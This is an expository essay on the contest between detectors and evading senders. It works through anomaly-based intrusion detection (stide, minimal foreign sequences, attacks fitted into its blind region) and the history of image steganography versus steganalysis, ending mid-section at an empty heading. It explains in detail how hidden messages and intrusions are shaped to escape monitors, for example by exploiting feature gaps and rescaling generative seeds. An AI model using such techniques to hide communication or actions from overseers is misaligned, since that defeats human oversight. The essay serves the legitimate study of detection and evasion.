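# Detectors and evading senders: can learning to detect keep pace when signals move outside the observed features?

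## Detectors, senders and the blind region

A detector is any procedure that measures some behaviour and decides from the measurements whether the behaviour is of a kind that somebody wants to find. Spam filters, programs that watch a company's servers for break-ins, and software that searches photographs for hidden messages are all detectors. A hawk's eye is also a detector in a looser sense. The party being sought often prefers to stay hidden and can change what it does. An intruder can rewrite an attack, a spammer can reword an advertisement, and a prey species can change its colouring over many generations. If the detector's designers then measure something more, the hidden party can change again.

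Two opposing intuitions about this contest each hold under some conditions. One is that a patient detector should eventually win, because every new measurement seems to close a hiding place for good. The other is that a patient evader should always have somewhere left to hide, because any behaviour has more properties than anyone can measure. Stating those conditions requires a few definitions.

The sender is whoever produces the signal or activity, whether or not anyone else is meant to read it. An intruder is a sender even though they want only an effect and are not writing to anyone. A spy who hides text in a holiday photograph also needs a receiver, a party who must be able to read the signal. This limits where the spy can move the signal, because it is useless if the receiver cannot read it there. When there is a receiver, the covert rate is how much hidden information the sender conveys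 per unit of innocent-looking material, for example in bits per pixel of the photograph.

A detector has two parts. The feature map, φ, takes an observation x (an email, an image, an hour of network traffic) and computes a list of quantities, φ(x), called features. The decision rule, d, takes this list and returns a verdict, flag or pass, so it cannot use anything φ leaves out. Retraining adjusts d to new examples and leaves φ unchanged, while feature expansion adds new measurements to φ. Much of what follows is about which of the two a given evasion requires.

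The last ingredient is the innocent distribution, the distribution of observations when no signal is present. Writers on steganography, the craft of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material, call it the cover distribution.

### Errors and the blind region

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of cases with an active sender that it passes. Moving the decision threshold trades one rate against the other. The detection error, P_E, is the smallest achievable average of the two rates. It is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect detector.

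P_E has a simple formula. Let P be the distribution of the features in innocent cases, Q their distribution when the sender is active, and A the set of feature values that the rule flags. The false-alarm rate is P(A) and the miss rate is 1 − Q(A), so their average is ½(1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]). The best rule makes the bracket as large as possible, and it does so by flagging exactly those values that are likelier under Q than under P. The largest value the bracket can take is the total variation distance between the two distributions, D(P, Q), which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. Hence

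P_E = ½(1 − D(P, Q)).

Suppose a detector's only feature is the number of failed logins in an hour, sorted into low, medium and high. Innocent hours are low 70% of the time, medium 20% and high 10%, while hours with an intruder are low 20%, medium 30% and high 50%. Medium and high counts are more likely with an intruder than without, so the best rule flags both. It raises a false alarm in 30% of innocent hours and misses 20% of hours with an intruder, so P_E is 0.25. If the intruder slows down until the failed logins follow the innocent pattern of 70%, 20% and 10%, D falls to 0 and P_E rises to 0.5. Any rule that uses only the login count then does no better than chance, however it is trained.

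P_E is a fair measure of how much information the features carry, but a poor measure of whether a detector is practical to use. It weights false alarms and misses equally, so it can make a detector look better than it is when innocent cases vastly outnumber the others. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, cite a network detector that caught 99.9% of the attacks in a standard test set with a false-alarm rate of 14%. The average of its two error rates is only about 0.07, but on a network with a million innocent connections a day, it would raise 140,000 false alarms (if the 14% refers to connections, which Gates and Taylor found unclear in the original). They point out that even a 1% rate can produce thousands of alerts a day.

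The blind region is the set of signals available to the sender that leave the features with their innocent distribution or one close to it, meaning that D(P, Q) is at most some small tolerance ε. For every signal in this region, P_E is at least ½(1 − ε), so with a tolerance of 0.02 even the best possible rule has a P_E of at least 0.49. The tolerance has to be stated for a particular amount of material, because a difference too small to notice in one email may become plain over ten thousand.

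The blind region depends on the feature map and not on the decision rule, so retraining cannot shrink it. Adding features cannot enlarge it, because a detector can always ignore the new ones and do what it did before. This makes precise the intuition that measurements close hiding places permanently. However, it applies to the best possible rule, and a real detector has to learn its rule from a finite set of examples.

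### Mimicry, relocation and drift

A detector that worked last year and works badly now may have met any of three different things, and people often lump them together.

A spammer can evade a filter that measures word counts by replacing suspicious words with ordinary ones and padding the advertisement with chatty paragraphs, so that its counts resemble those of normal mail. This is mimicry, in which the signal stays in the measured features but the sender makes those features look innocent. Another spammer might put the whole advertisement in an attached picture. This is relocation, because the signal has moved to something the filter does not measure. The filter can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to evade it. If the firm using it takes on a mortgage business, its staff begin to write to one another about loans and interest rates, and the filter starts to flag their mail. This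 change in the distribution of innocent mail is usually called drift.

Retraining the decision rule on the same features, with as many fresh, correctly labelled examples as it can use, distinguishes mimicry from relocation. If detection recovers, the disguise was imperfect and some trace of the signal remained in the features. If detection stays at the level of guessing, the signal has left those features, and only feature expansion can help. Perfect mimicry of the measured features is therefore always relocation to unmeasured ones. For example, if the padded advertisement matches ordinary mail in every word count and a reader still gets the sales pitch, something the filter does not count, such as word order, must carry the pitch.

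Drift matters most to anomaly detectors, which have no examples of the sender's activity to learn from. They model normal behaviour and flag departures from it. The approach dates from a 1987 paper in which Dorothy Denning proposed that breaking into a computer involves using it abnormally, so a record of abnormal use would reveal the break-in. In the terms above, she assumed that attacks lie outside the blind region. Gates and Taylor accept that this may have been true of single machines in 1987 but doubt that it is true of networks, partly because normal network traffic never becomes stable. They also collect cases of strange traffic with harmless causes. A study of a computer science department's network in 1990 found a broadcast storm, a malfunctioning "babbling" machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, but no attacks. A 2005 study sorted network anomalies into eight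 classes, only four of which were potentially malicious.

Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy for drift, but that data may contain the sender's own activity. Gates and Taylor cite one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on which 138 outside machines scanned the site's addresses, making about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on that day's traffic as normal would have learned to treat scanning as normal. Contaminated training data widens the range of activity the detector passes, even if the sender has done nothing clever.

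### Data never recorded and data never combined

A signal can lie outside the features for two reasons. First, the detector may never have recorded the data that carry it. For example, a text-only filter cannot read an attached picture, and a log of which programs ran does not show which files they opened. Second, the detector may have recorded all the relevant data, but each piece looks innocent on its own and the signal lies in a combination that the detector never computes.

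A simple example uses parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Suppose innocent material contains groups of three bits, each bit an independent fair coin toss. The sender conveys one bit of message per group, making the parity even to send 0 and odd to send 1. To send 0, the sender picks at random among the four groups with even parity: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each position holds a one in exactly two of these groups, and each pair of positions takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each. A detector that measures only the frequency of ones in each position and the correlation between every pair of positions therefore gets the same results as it would for innocent material, so D is 0 and P_E is 0.5.

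The detector can go from guessing to near-certainty by adding one feature, the parity of all three bits, which it can compute from data it already has. This parity is even half the time in innocent material, but always even when the sender is transmitting a string of zeros. The rule "flag if all of the last ten groups are even" therefore never misses such a sender. Innocent material triggers it with probability 1 in 1,024, so the average error is 1 in 2,048.

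The same construction works for any number of bits. With n of them, every selection of n − 1 looks like pure coin-tossing, and only a feature that uses all n reveals anything. (The message does need some pattern, such as the string of zeros here. If the message bits themselves look like coin tosses, so does their parity.)

The two kinds of blindness need different remedies. The defender needs a new sensor to capture unrecorded data, but it cannot recover past signals because the old logs do not contain what it measures. Uncombined data are already in the archive, so an analyst who later thinks of the right combination can still find past signals. Finding that combination is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of features.

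### A detector in full: stide

Stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding", is a real detector from computer security that is simple enough to work through completely. Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues at the University of New Mexico developed it in the 1990s, modeling it on how an immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Stide monitors system calls, the requests a running program makes to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file, start another process or connect to a network. It focuses on programs that run with full administrator privileges on Unix machines, because an intruder who takes over one of them controls the computer.

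Stide starts with a record of the program's calls in normal use. It slides a window of fixed length w along this record one call at a time and stores every run of w consecutive calls. In operation, it slides the same window along the new trace and marks each run 0 if an identical run is in the store and 1 if not. It then adds up the ones over a stretch of, for example, twenty successive windows, so that clusters of mismatches stand out. The feature map thus reduces the trace to a string of zeros and ones. Stide does not record the calls' arguments, so opening a harmless file and opening the password file produce the same symbol. The string also omits how often a run occurred, so a run that occurred once in two million calls gets the same 0 as one that occurred a hundred thousand times.

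To see how the window length affects detection, suppose the normal record is a b c b a b c b a and the new trace is a b a.

| Window length | Runs in the normal record | Runs in the trace "a b a" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ab, bc, cb, ba | ab, ba | Both runs known, no alarm |
| 3 | abc, bcb, cba, bab | aba | Run unknown, alarm |

In normal use, the pair a, b is always followed by c. The new trace breaks that rule, but detecting this requires examining three calls at once. At window length 2, the trace lies in the blind region. The blindness is of the uncombined kind because all three calls are recorded but stide never examines them together.

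The sequence a b a is a minimal foreign sequence, a term from *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002). A foreign sequence is one that never occurs in the normal record. It is minimal if it consists of familiar calls and every shorter run inside it does occur there. If a minimal foreign sequence of length m appears in a trace whose other calls are ordinary, stide misses it exactly when the window is shorter than m. Every run that such a window picks out inside the sequence is already in the store, so stide returns only zeros, and summing the mismatches afterwards still gives zero. If the window is at least as long as m, some window contains the whole sequence. No stored run can contain it, since it never occurred in normal use, so stide returns a 1.

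The blind region of stide at window length w consists of the traces that contain no foreign sequence of length w or less. Lengthening the window by one removes only the traces whose shortest foreign sequence has length w + 1.

### Why six?

Tan and Maxion arrived at this account while trying to explain why a window length of six worked. Steven Hofmeyr and colleagues at the University of New Mexico had reported in 1998 that the best length was six or slightly more, and other researchers had adopted six although nobody knew the reason. One group was somewhat surprised to find that a window of two caught attacks in its own data just as well.

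Tan and Maxion began by repeating the original work on the New Mexico data, which has six sets of traces, each with normal records of a program and records of attacks on it. The most important set came from sendmail, a program that delivers mail, and had 346 normal traces containing about 1.8 million calls. They ran two detectors, stide and the older variant that Hofmeyr's group had used, which measures how far a run of calls differs from its nearest match in the store. With both detectors, almost every attack produced mismatches at short windows. The case for a window of six rested entirely on one trace, from an attack named "decode", which produced no mismatches until the window reached that length.

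They then searched the sendmail attack traces for minimal foreign sequences. Ten of the eleven traces contained at least one of length two. The eleventh, the silent decode trace, contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open, at lines 79 to 84 of the file. Every shorter run within those six calls occurred somewhere in the normal record, though rarely. The required window of six therefore depended on this one trace. Tan and Maxion note that a window of two would have sufficed if the researchers had joined it to the other decode trace. If the sequence had been longer, the window would have had to be larger. One of the other traces contained a minimal foreign sequence of twenty calls, so lengths well beyond six do occur in practice.

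To test the explanation independently of quirks in the New Mexico data, Tan and Maxion generated an artificial record of a million symbols from an alphabet of eight, planted minimal foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9 in test streams, and ran stide with every window length from 2 to 15. Stide responded if and only if its window was at least as long as the planted sequence. A second detector, run on the same data, caught every planted sequence at every window length. It used a Markov model, which estimates how probable each event is given the events just before it. The comparison shows how much of stide's blindness comes from discarding frequencies. The planted sequences consisted of runs that each made up at most 0.5% of the normal record, and a detector that tracks probabilities can respond to these rare runs without examining the whole sequence. That advantage was partly built into the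 test, because Tan and Maxion chose rare runs expecting the Markov detector to respond to them. A foreign sequence assembled from common runs would give a short-window Markov detector much less to respond to.

Their result means that a defender who has only normal data cannot calculate the right window length. Calculating it requires finding the shortest foreign sequence in each attack the defender wants to catch and taking the length of the longest of these, but foreign sequences by definition do not occur in normal data. Tan and Maxion also caution that nobody had established that the foreign sequences in the attack traces came from the attacks. The six calls in the decode trace might be innocent behavior that the normal record was too short to include.

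### Attacks that fit the blind region

None of the New Mexico attacks was designed to evade stide. The decode trace fell into the blind region of short windows by chance. Tan and Maxion ended their paper by asking whether an attacker who knew the detector could put an attack there deliberately, and said their first results suggested this was possible.

Later the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) gave a fuller answer in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. They altered existing common attacks so that the traces fell where the detector has no response. The altered attacks still ran, and the detector missed them while they were under way. According to Tan and colleagues, no earlier study had given attackers a systematic way of undermining a detector of this type. The advance over the earlier paper was to show that the blind region matters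 in practice, because some attacks whose traces fall there still do damage.

It is less certain how far the result carries over to a working installation. Kayacık, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, in *Evolutionary Computation as an Artificial Attacker*, object that the early evasion studies, including this one, counted only what the attacker does after taking control of a program and left out the alarms that the break-in itself may raise. An intruder whose actions after the break-in are perfectly disguised can still be detected while breaking in. In the terms used here, the sender chooses only part of the trace, and the rest may lie outside the blind region.

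### The price of a wider window

A defender who widens the window still catches everything the narrower one caught, but may get more false alarms. Tan and Maxion say that an overlong window uses extra computing power and does not affect accuracy, which is right for misses but not for false alarms. For example, the normal toy record a b c b a b c b a contains every run of six calls in the trace b a b c b a b, but not the full run of seven, so stide is silent up to window length 6 and raises an alarm at 7. That alarm is false. The program repeats the cycle a b c b, and the trace is a normal stretch of that cycle, missing from the record only because the record ends one call too soon.

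The problem grows quickly with the length of the run. The largest repertoire of system calls in the New Mexico data has 53 types, which allows 53² = 2,809 different runs of length two, 148,877 of length three, and 53⁶, or about 22 billion, of length six. The largest normal record, from a printing program at MIT, has 2,915,394 calls, so it could contain at most about one in 7,600 of the possible runs of six, even if no run repeated. Stide works only because programs are very repetitive and most of the 22 billion runs would never arise in honest use. But the defender cannot tell from the record whether a missing run is one the program never makes or one it has not made yet.

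An experiment that Tan and Maxion ran for another purpose shows the shortage of data. Wenke Lee and Dong Xiang had proposed choosing window lengths by conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next call is given the calls before it. In the sendmail data this uncertainty drops almost to zero at lengths of six or seven, which looked like a natural place to stop. Tan and Maxion plotted the same measure against window length for 100,000 and for 500,000 symbols picked at random from an alphabet of 53. The curve had nearly the same shape and also reached zero at six, although random data has no regularity that could explain the drop. The drop probably occurs because almost every run of that length appears only once, so whatever followed it seems inevitable. A detector with a window that long can memorise the record, but it has very little basis for judging sequences that are not in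 it.

### The question over many rounds

In one round of the contest, a defender using stide picks a window, the attacker fits an attack into the blind region, and the defender widens the window or begins to record the calls' arguments. What happens after many such rounds depends on the usable part of the blind region, meaning the undetectable signals that are still worth sending. An undetectable signal may be worthless to the sender because it no longer does the damage, the receiver can no longer read it, or the sender loses more than it gains by sending it.

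Some activities have a conserved feature, a measurable property that the sender cannot change without losing the purpose of the activity. If a detector measures a conserved feature, and innocent behaviour rarely shows the value that the sender must keep, the usable part of the blind region is empty, however large the region is. In all other cases, the natural measure of the usable part is the most that a sender can accomplish from inside it, denoted V. For a hidden message, V would be the highest covert rate, and for an intrusion, the most damage.

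Adding features never enlarges a blind region, so V cannot rise as long as the detector keeps its old features and neither the innocent distribution nor the sender's options change. V can rise again only if something outside the detector changes. The sender may gain new means, such as a file format that did not exist when the designers chose their features, or innocent behaviour may drift until something that used to stand out becomes ordinary. Even without such changes, V might stop falling well above zero, either because no measurement would reveal what is left or because finding the right measurement takes more data than the defender will ever have. The question is whether V falls towards zero, levels off above it or repeatedly rises again as the detector adds features and the sender adapts over many rounds.

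## How image steganography and its detectors answered each other

Image steganography has unusually good records of this contest. The sender's gain is a payload in bits, so V is the largest payload that stays undetectable. For more than twenty years, researchers on both sides have published their methods and tested them on shared collections of photographs, so we can see how individual rounds affected V.

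The sender hides a message by slightly changing an ordinary picture, called the cover image. The result is a stego image, and a receiver with the right key can read the message from it. Steganalysis is the task of telling stego images from covers.

### Small changes and the traces they leave

A pixel in a greyscale photograph is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One of the simplest methods overwrites the last binary digit of each pixel with a bit of the message. This changes the pixel by at most one, which is too little to see, but it leaves a trace in the number of pixels at each value. A pixel of value 100 can become 101 and vice versa, but neither can become 99 or 102. If a photograph has 600 pixels of value 100 and 400 of value 101, a message that fills the picture leaves about 500 of each, and every other such pair evens out in the same way. A sender can avoid this by adding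 or subtracting one at random whenever the last digit doesn't match the message bit.

The detector then has to look at neighbouring pixels. Four pixels in a clear sky might have the values 52, 52, 52, 52, with differences of 0, 0, 0. Raising the second value by one changes the differences to 1, −1, 0, a combination that is rare in sky and common in grass. A detector can count how often each combination occurs in the whole picture and use the table of counts, called a co-occurrence matrix, as features.

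The JPEG format cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as 64 coefficients, one for its average brightness and 63, called AC coefficients, for patterns of increasing fineness. The coefficients are rounded, which makes most of the AC coefficients zero. Senders usually change the non-zero ones by one step, so researchers often give JPEG payloads in bits per non-zero AC coefficient. nsF5, a scheme from the 2000s, moves coefficients one step towards zero, regardless of what the picture shows there. Detectors for JPEG images compare coefficients within a block and between neighbouring blocks.

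Later schemes choose where to make their changes. The usual framework, which Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, set out clearly, gives every pixel a cost ρ for changing it by one, high in smooth areas and low in busy ones. The sender wants the lowest total cost at which the message still fits. When each pixel may go up or down by one at equal cost, the solution is to change it with probability

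π = 2e^(−λρ) / (1 + 2e^(−λρ)),

where λ is a constant that the sender adjusts until the picture holds the whole message. Special codes come close to this ideal in practice, and the receiver does not need to know which pixels changed.

For example, suppose half the pixels are in textured areas and have a cost of 1, the other half are in smooth areas and have a cost of 3, and λ is 2. The sender then changes about 21% of the textured pixels and 0.5% of the smooth ones. The picture carries about half a bit per pixel, with 95% of the message in the textured half. This adaptive sender changes 10.9% of all pixels, while spreading the changes evenly would carry the same payload by changing 8.5%, but nearly all of the adaptive sender's changes are in textured areas, where natural variation hides them.

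### Preserving the detector's own features

The framework does not specify how to set the costs. One obvious approach is to preserve the features that detectors use. Jan Kodovský and Jessica Fridrich tried this in the Feature-Correction Method, which makes further changes to the image after embedding to bring the features back towards their original values. The method hid messages well from detectors that used the corrected feature set, but made them easier to detect with slightly different sets. This is because the corrections add to the disturbance in features that the method does not correct.

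Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas published HUGO in 2010 as an attempt to avoid this problem by using a much larger model. If the sender approximately preserves a model far larger than any detector's feature set, a detector should have no features outside the model to use. HUGO's model counts triples of successive pixel differences. Each difference can take any of the 181 values from −90 to 90, so there are 181³ = 5,929,741 possible triples. The model counts straight and diagonal directions separately, which doubles the total to 11,859,482 dimensions.

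A 512 by 512 picture has only 262,144 pixels, or about one for every 45 dimensions. A detector could hardly learn a decision rule from so many nearly empty counts. The sender avoids this problem because HUGO only has to compute how much each possible change would disturb the counts of one picture. A sender can therefore use a much larger model than a detector can.

HUGO's designers then invited others to attack it in a contest called BOSS ("Break Our Steganographic System"). Entrants had to tell covers from pictures that carried HUGO messages at 0.4 bits per pixel. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 13 kilobytes, or several pages of text.

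### The edge of HUGO's model

*On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to Incomplete Cover Model* (2011), by Kodovský, Fridrich and Vojtěch Holub, reported that existing features could already detect HUGO. At 0.4 bits per pixel, these features gave a P_E of 0.196, even though HUGO roughly preserved nearly twelve million quantities. HUGO's model covered many values of one kind of statistic, but other statistics of the same pixels still carried evidence of the hidden message.

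The most telling attack by Kodovský and colleagues exploited a cut-off in HUGO's model. The model had almost twelve million dimensions, but it only covered differences of up to 90 between neighbouring pixels, which can differ by as much as 255. The cut-off left a mark around 90 in the histogram of pixel differences, although it had looked harmless because larger differences are rare and occur only at sharp edges in a picture. Kodovský and colleagues added four features that measured the histogram at that point, and P_E fell from 0.196 to 0.128. These are the error rates of trained detectors, so they give only a lower bound on the distance D between cover and stego features, which rose from 0.61 to 0.74.

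To close the weakness the defender had found, the sender extended the model from 90 to 255, the largest difference possible. This left no edge to measure, so the four features became useless again. The extended model is more than twenty times larger on paper, but the sender only had to change one constant in a program and gave up no payload.

### How tuning led MOD into a gap

The second scheme that Kodovský and colleagues examined, MOD, hides messages in JPEG images. Its designers set the parameters of its embedding costs to make messages as hard as possible to detect with a particular set of 548 features. At a payload of 0.10, those features gave a P_E of 0.41, not far from guessing.

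One part of the feature set, however, covered only some of the coefficients, and about 95% of MOD's changes fell in the ones it missed. Nobody had planned this, but settings that moved changes into the uncovered coefficients scored better, so the tuning kept them. When Kodovský and colleagues enlarged the features to cover the missing coefficients, P_E fell from 0.41 to 0.02, so a scheme that had looked nearly undetectable became almost perfectly detectable. The payload was numerically a quarter of the one used in BOSS, though the units differ.

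They call this failure "overtraining to an incomplete model." It does more harm than failing to hide from other detectors. A sender who favors changes that the chosen features miss will concentrate the changes there, and a concentrated disturbance is easier to find once somebody measures it. In the terms of the previous section, MOD relocated its signal because the tuning rewarded relocation, and the next feature expansion could find all of it at once.

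In the same paper, the enlarged features on their own did worse than the old ones against the older nsF5, which nobody had tuned to those 548 features. The rule that extra features never enlarge a blind region holds only if the detector keeps the old ones. If a defender replaced the old features to catch the newest scheme, a sender could go back to an old method. The defender therefore has to add new features to the old ones, and the feature set grows with every round.

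### Rich models

Steganalysts accepted that growth and, after BOSS, built rich models, which are feature sets with tens of thousands of dimensions that combine many different small models of the relations between neighbouring pixels. A sender gains little by preserving one of these small models if a change still disturbs dozens of others.

The first step is to remove the picture's content and leave its noise. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2020) reproduces one filter that does this by multiplying each pixel in a 5 by 5 square by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The weights in every row are symmetrical and sum to zero, so the output is zero for a flat patch or an even slope from dark to light. The centre weight is −12/12, so changing the middle pixel by one still changes the output by one. Rich models apply many such filters, count combinations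 of the outputs in co-occurrence matrices, and pass the counts to an ensemble classifier, a large group of simple classifiers that decides by majority vote. According to Chaumont, this approach was the main way of detecting hidden messages in images for almost ten years.

Detectors also began to exploit the sender's choice of pixels. An adaptive scheme has to favor textured areas, and the defender usually knows the scheme, though not the key. The defender can therefore estimate from the suspect picture which pixels the sender would probably have changed, and the detector can give those pixels more weight. Steganalysts call this selection-channel awareness. It limits how far a sender should concentrate changes in the pixels that seem safest, because changes are easier to detect where the defender expects them.

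Designers of hiding schemes also learned from HUGO and MOD not to rely on preserving a particular detector's features. S-UNIWARD, for pixels, and J-UNIWARD, for JPEG coefficients, instead score the distortion from each change by how hard the surrounding area is to predict in several directions. The score is low only where the picture is irregular in all of those directions. UERD, another JPEG scheme, also adapts to the picture's content. These methods give up some protection against a known detector, but they are less vulnerable when the next detector measures something new.

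### Networks that learn the features

Rich models relied on filters designed by people. From about 2015, neural networks learned the filters instead. The first networks came close to the results of rich models but did not match them. Chaumont puts the gains up to 2017 at less than 10%, far below the gains neural networks had brought to object recognition, and they often took a lot of design effort. Several networks that appeared between late 2017 and 2018, including Ye-Net, Yedroudj-Net and SRNet, clearly outperformed rich models.

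Neural-network detectors repeat much of what earlier detectors computed. Yedroudj-Net begins with 30 filters from the rich models, and Chaumont compares the next layer of such networks to the filter banks of earlier detectors. He finds no earlier counterpart for the later layers, which add up weak evidence from many filtered versions of the picture. SRNet learns its own filters instead of using fixed ones. It also keeps the picture at full size through its first seven blocks, because shrinking it averages neighbouring values and can wipe out the faint noise that embedding leaves.

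This blurs the distinction between retraining and feature expansion. A network learns its feature map φ and its decision rule d together, so training it on a new hiding scheme also searches for new features. If detection recovers after retraining, the signal may have left the old network's features while remaining in the pixels. A learned detector's limit is harder to state than the edge at 90 was, because it depends on which functions of the pixels the network can represent and which of those it learns from its training examples.

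Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography*, measured something close to the size of a learned detector's blind region. They studied networks that estimate the length of a hidden message. For each test picture, they raised the payload step by step and plotted the network's average estimate. At first the estimate may not move, because the changes fit into places where the network cannot distinguish them from natural noise. As the payload grows, the changes spread into more predictable areas, and the estimate begins to rise at what they call the reactive payload. From the estimable payload onward, the estimate follows the true length.

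They compared an older detector, assembled from fifteen separately trained SRNets, with a newer one trained as a single network. For S-UNIWARD, the average reactive payload fell by about 12%, from 0.216 bits per pixel with the older detector to 0.191 with the newer one. The estimable payload fell by about a third, from 1.115 to 0.754. The newer detector thus improved mostly where detection was already possible, and did much less to shrink the range of payloads to which neither detector responded. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, 0.191 bits per pixel would still be about 1.5 kilobytes.

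These figures are averages over widely differing pictures, and they depend on thresholds that Kaziakhmedov and colleagues chose because they seemed, by eye, to fit the curves. The figures describe the region where two particular detectors did not react, which may be larger than the region where no pixel-based detector could react. A network trained only to separate covers from stego images might respond earlier.

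### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

*PENet+* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for established JPEG schemes. It uses 24,000 colour photographs from ALASKA2, a standard collection, with 19,000 kept for the final test. The paper introduces a lighter version of PENet, an existing network that combines rich-model filters with the attention mechanism used in language models, and compares the two. The table shows one minus the reported accuracy. With equal numbers of stego images and covers, this is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates, so P_E is at most this value.

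| Detector | nsF5, 0.2 | nsF5, 0.4 | J-UNIWARD, 0.2 | J-UNIWARD, 0.4 | UERD, 0.2 | UERD, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENet, retrained | 0.255 | 0.069 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.425 | 0.224 |
| PENet+, medium size | 0.240 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.203 | 0.115 |

At the higher payload, the newer network is wrong in about 6% to 12% of cases, and halving the payload roughly doubles or triples the error. Such detectors catch large messages in single pictures fairly well, but they are still far from reliable for screening, where innocent pictures vastly outnumber those with hidden messages.

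The two rows also show why a high error rate may not mean good hiding. At a payload of 0.2, J-UNIWARD looks nearly safe from PENet but quite exposed to PENet+, a slimmed-down copy of the same network. It is odd that PENet+ does so much better with about 4% of the computation, and the retrained PENet may have trained badly on these images. Changing only the width of PENet+ moves its error on J-UNIWARD at 0.2 from 0.153 to 0.290. An and colleagues also leave the unit of payload unclear, describing it as bits per pixel but abbreviating it as "bpc", so the comparison between detectors is safer than the comparison between hiding schemes. Still, PENet+ misclassified the old nsF5 more often than J-UNIWARD at the lower payload.

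Much recent work on the sender's side trains a network to do the hiding, often of a whole picture inside another. Nominally that is 24 bits in every colour pixel, many times the payload at which HUGO was already detectable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested twelve learned hiding methods, seven for pictures and five for text, against eight detectors. Detection was nearly perfect when a detector had trained on the same method and the same kind of pictures. It deteriorated sharply on methods that the detector had not met. The messages were therefore plainly visible in the pixels, and detectors lacked only the right examples. (Training pictures that differ from the ones under inspection do similar damage to older kinds of detector, and *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) tries to reduce it by building a training set for each target.)

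A detector can need surprisingly few examples. *StegGNN* (2026) presents a hiding method based on graph neural networks and tests it by retraining SRNet on increasing numbers of cover and stego image pairs. SRNet exceeded 95% accuracy with about 100 pairs. *StegGNN* treats needing these pairs as a practical obstacle for the detector, which it may be if the detector's owner cannot obtain the hiding program. But the signal was well outside the blind region, and a sender would have to reduce the payload to get it back inside.

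*Style as Cover* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a method that hides pictures in stylised images. The networks SRNet and SiaStegNet detected it with 51.5% and 51.0% accuracy, and the results stayed near 50% as the number of training pairs rose. Detection accuracy exceeded 60% for most of the earlier methods in the comparison. The lack of improvement with more data is better evidence of hiding than a low score alone, but both networks predate the method, and neither is known to suit stylised images. An and colleagues recount an earlier test in which SiaStegNet reached only 50.45% on a colour version of a standard hiding scheme at a payload of 0.4. PENet reached 80.03% on the same task, so the hidden data was detectable and SiaStegNet had failed to detect it.

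Wu and Wang use a detector's score to design the hiding scheme itself. They ask a large language model to write small programs that assign costs to pixels, keep the programs whose messages best resist an already trained SRNet, and have the model vary those. This risks overtraining, since a program can score well by exploiting a quirk of that one trained network. A second stage partly guards against this by training a fresh SRNet against each promising program before choosing the best. The procedure is thus a short version of the repeated games between embedder and detector that other researchers use. Wu and Wang report that the surviving programs significantly outperform existing ones. But the programs are always scored against an SRNet, just as MOD was always scored on the same 548 features, so only detectors of a different design could show whether the changes are again concentrated where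 the scoring detector misses them.

### Moving the message into the seed

All of these schemes alter a finished picture or train a network to combine two. A newer approach uses the message to generate the picture. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from a seed, an array of random numbers, and turn it into a picture that fits a written prompt. A sender can put the message in the seed, generate the picture and post it. The recipient can then run the process approximately backwards to get from the picture to the seed. A different message would produce a different picture, so there is no original to compare the posted one with.

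*Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) targets a scheme of this type by Xiaoxiao Hu and colleagues. Detectors that inspect the pictures practically cannot detect it. The seed in Stable Diffusion 1.5 consists of 16,384 numbers, which should be independent draws from a normal distribution. Hu's scheme writes the message as 16,384 plus and minus ones and mixes them with a secret rotation, so that each resulting number looks much like a normal draw. The receiver recovers the seed from the picture, undoes the rotation and reads the signs, about 97.5% of which are correct.

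Levecque and colleagues treated the seed's 16,384 numbers as the coordinates of one point and measured its distance from the origin, called the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. For a list of plus and minus ones, the norm is always √16,384 = 128, and a rotation does not change it. The norm of an innocent seed varies slightly around 128, with a variance of about ½, so a seed that carries a secret message has a norm that is too regular. Earlier tests could not detect this because they compared the distributions of the numbers one at a time, just as the detector in the parity example could not find a pattern that depends on all the bits at once.

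The detector has to recover the seed from the picture, and errors in the recovery blur the difference between innocent and stego pictures. The variance was 5.50 for innocent pictures and 4.91 for stego ones. For a single picture P_E was 0.484, barely better than guessing. The small differences add up when the detector examines several pictures that either all carry messages or all do not. P_E fell to 0.450 for ten pictures and 0.340 for a hundred. With a more exact generating process, which used 50 steps instead of 20, P_E for a hundred pictures was 0.300. The blind region therefore shrinks as the sender posts more pictures. In many settings the safe payload per pixel keeps falling as the amount of material grows, which is known as the square-root law.

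The same paper also describes a countermeasure for the sender. Before generating a picture, the sender draws a random norm from the innocent distribution and scales the seed to match. Scaling leaves the signs unchanged, so the receiver again reads about 97.5% of the bits correctly. P_E returned to about 0.5 even for large batches, so the sender had again evaded a new feature without losing payload.

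Levecque and colleagues conclude that the stego and cover seeds now have identical distributions, but their experiment confirms this only for the norm. Hu's rotation arranges the message in 64-by-64 tables and multiplies each table on both sides by the same secret matrix. This preserves the table's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches space in different directions. The singular values of a table of random plus and minus ones are distributed almost, but not exactly, like those of a table of normal draws. A detector could look for this difference, though it may be too small to measure in the recovered seed.

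### Whether the hiding place became smaller

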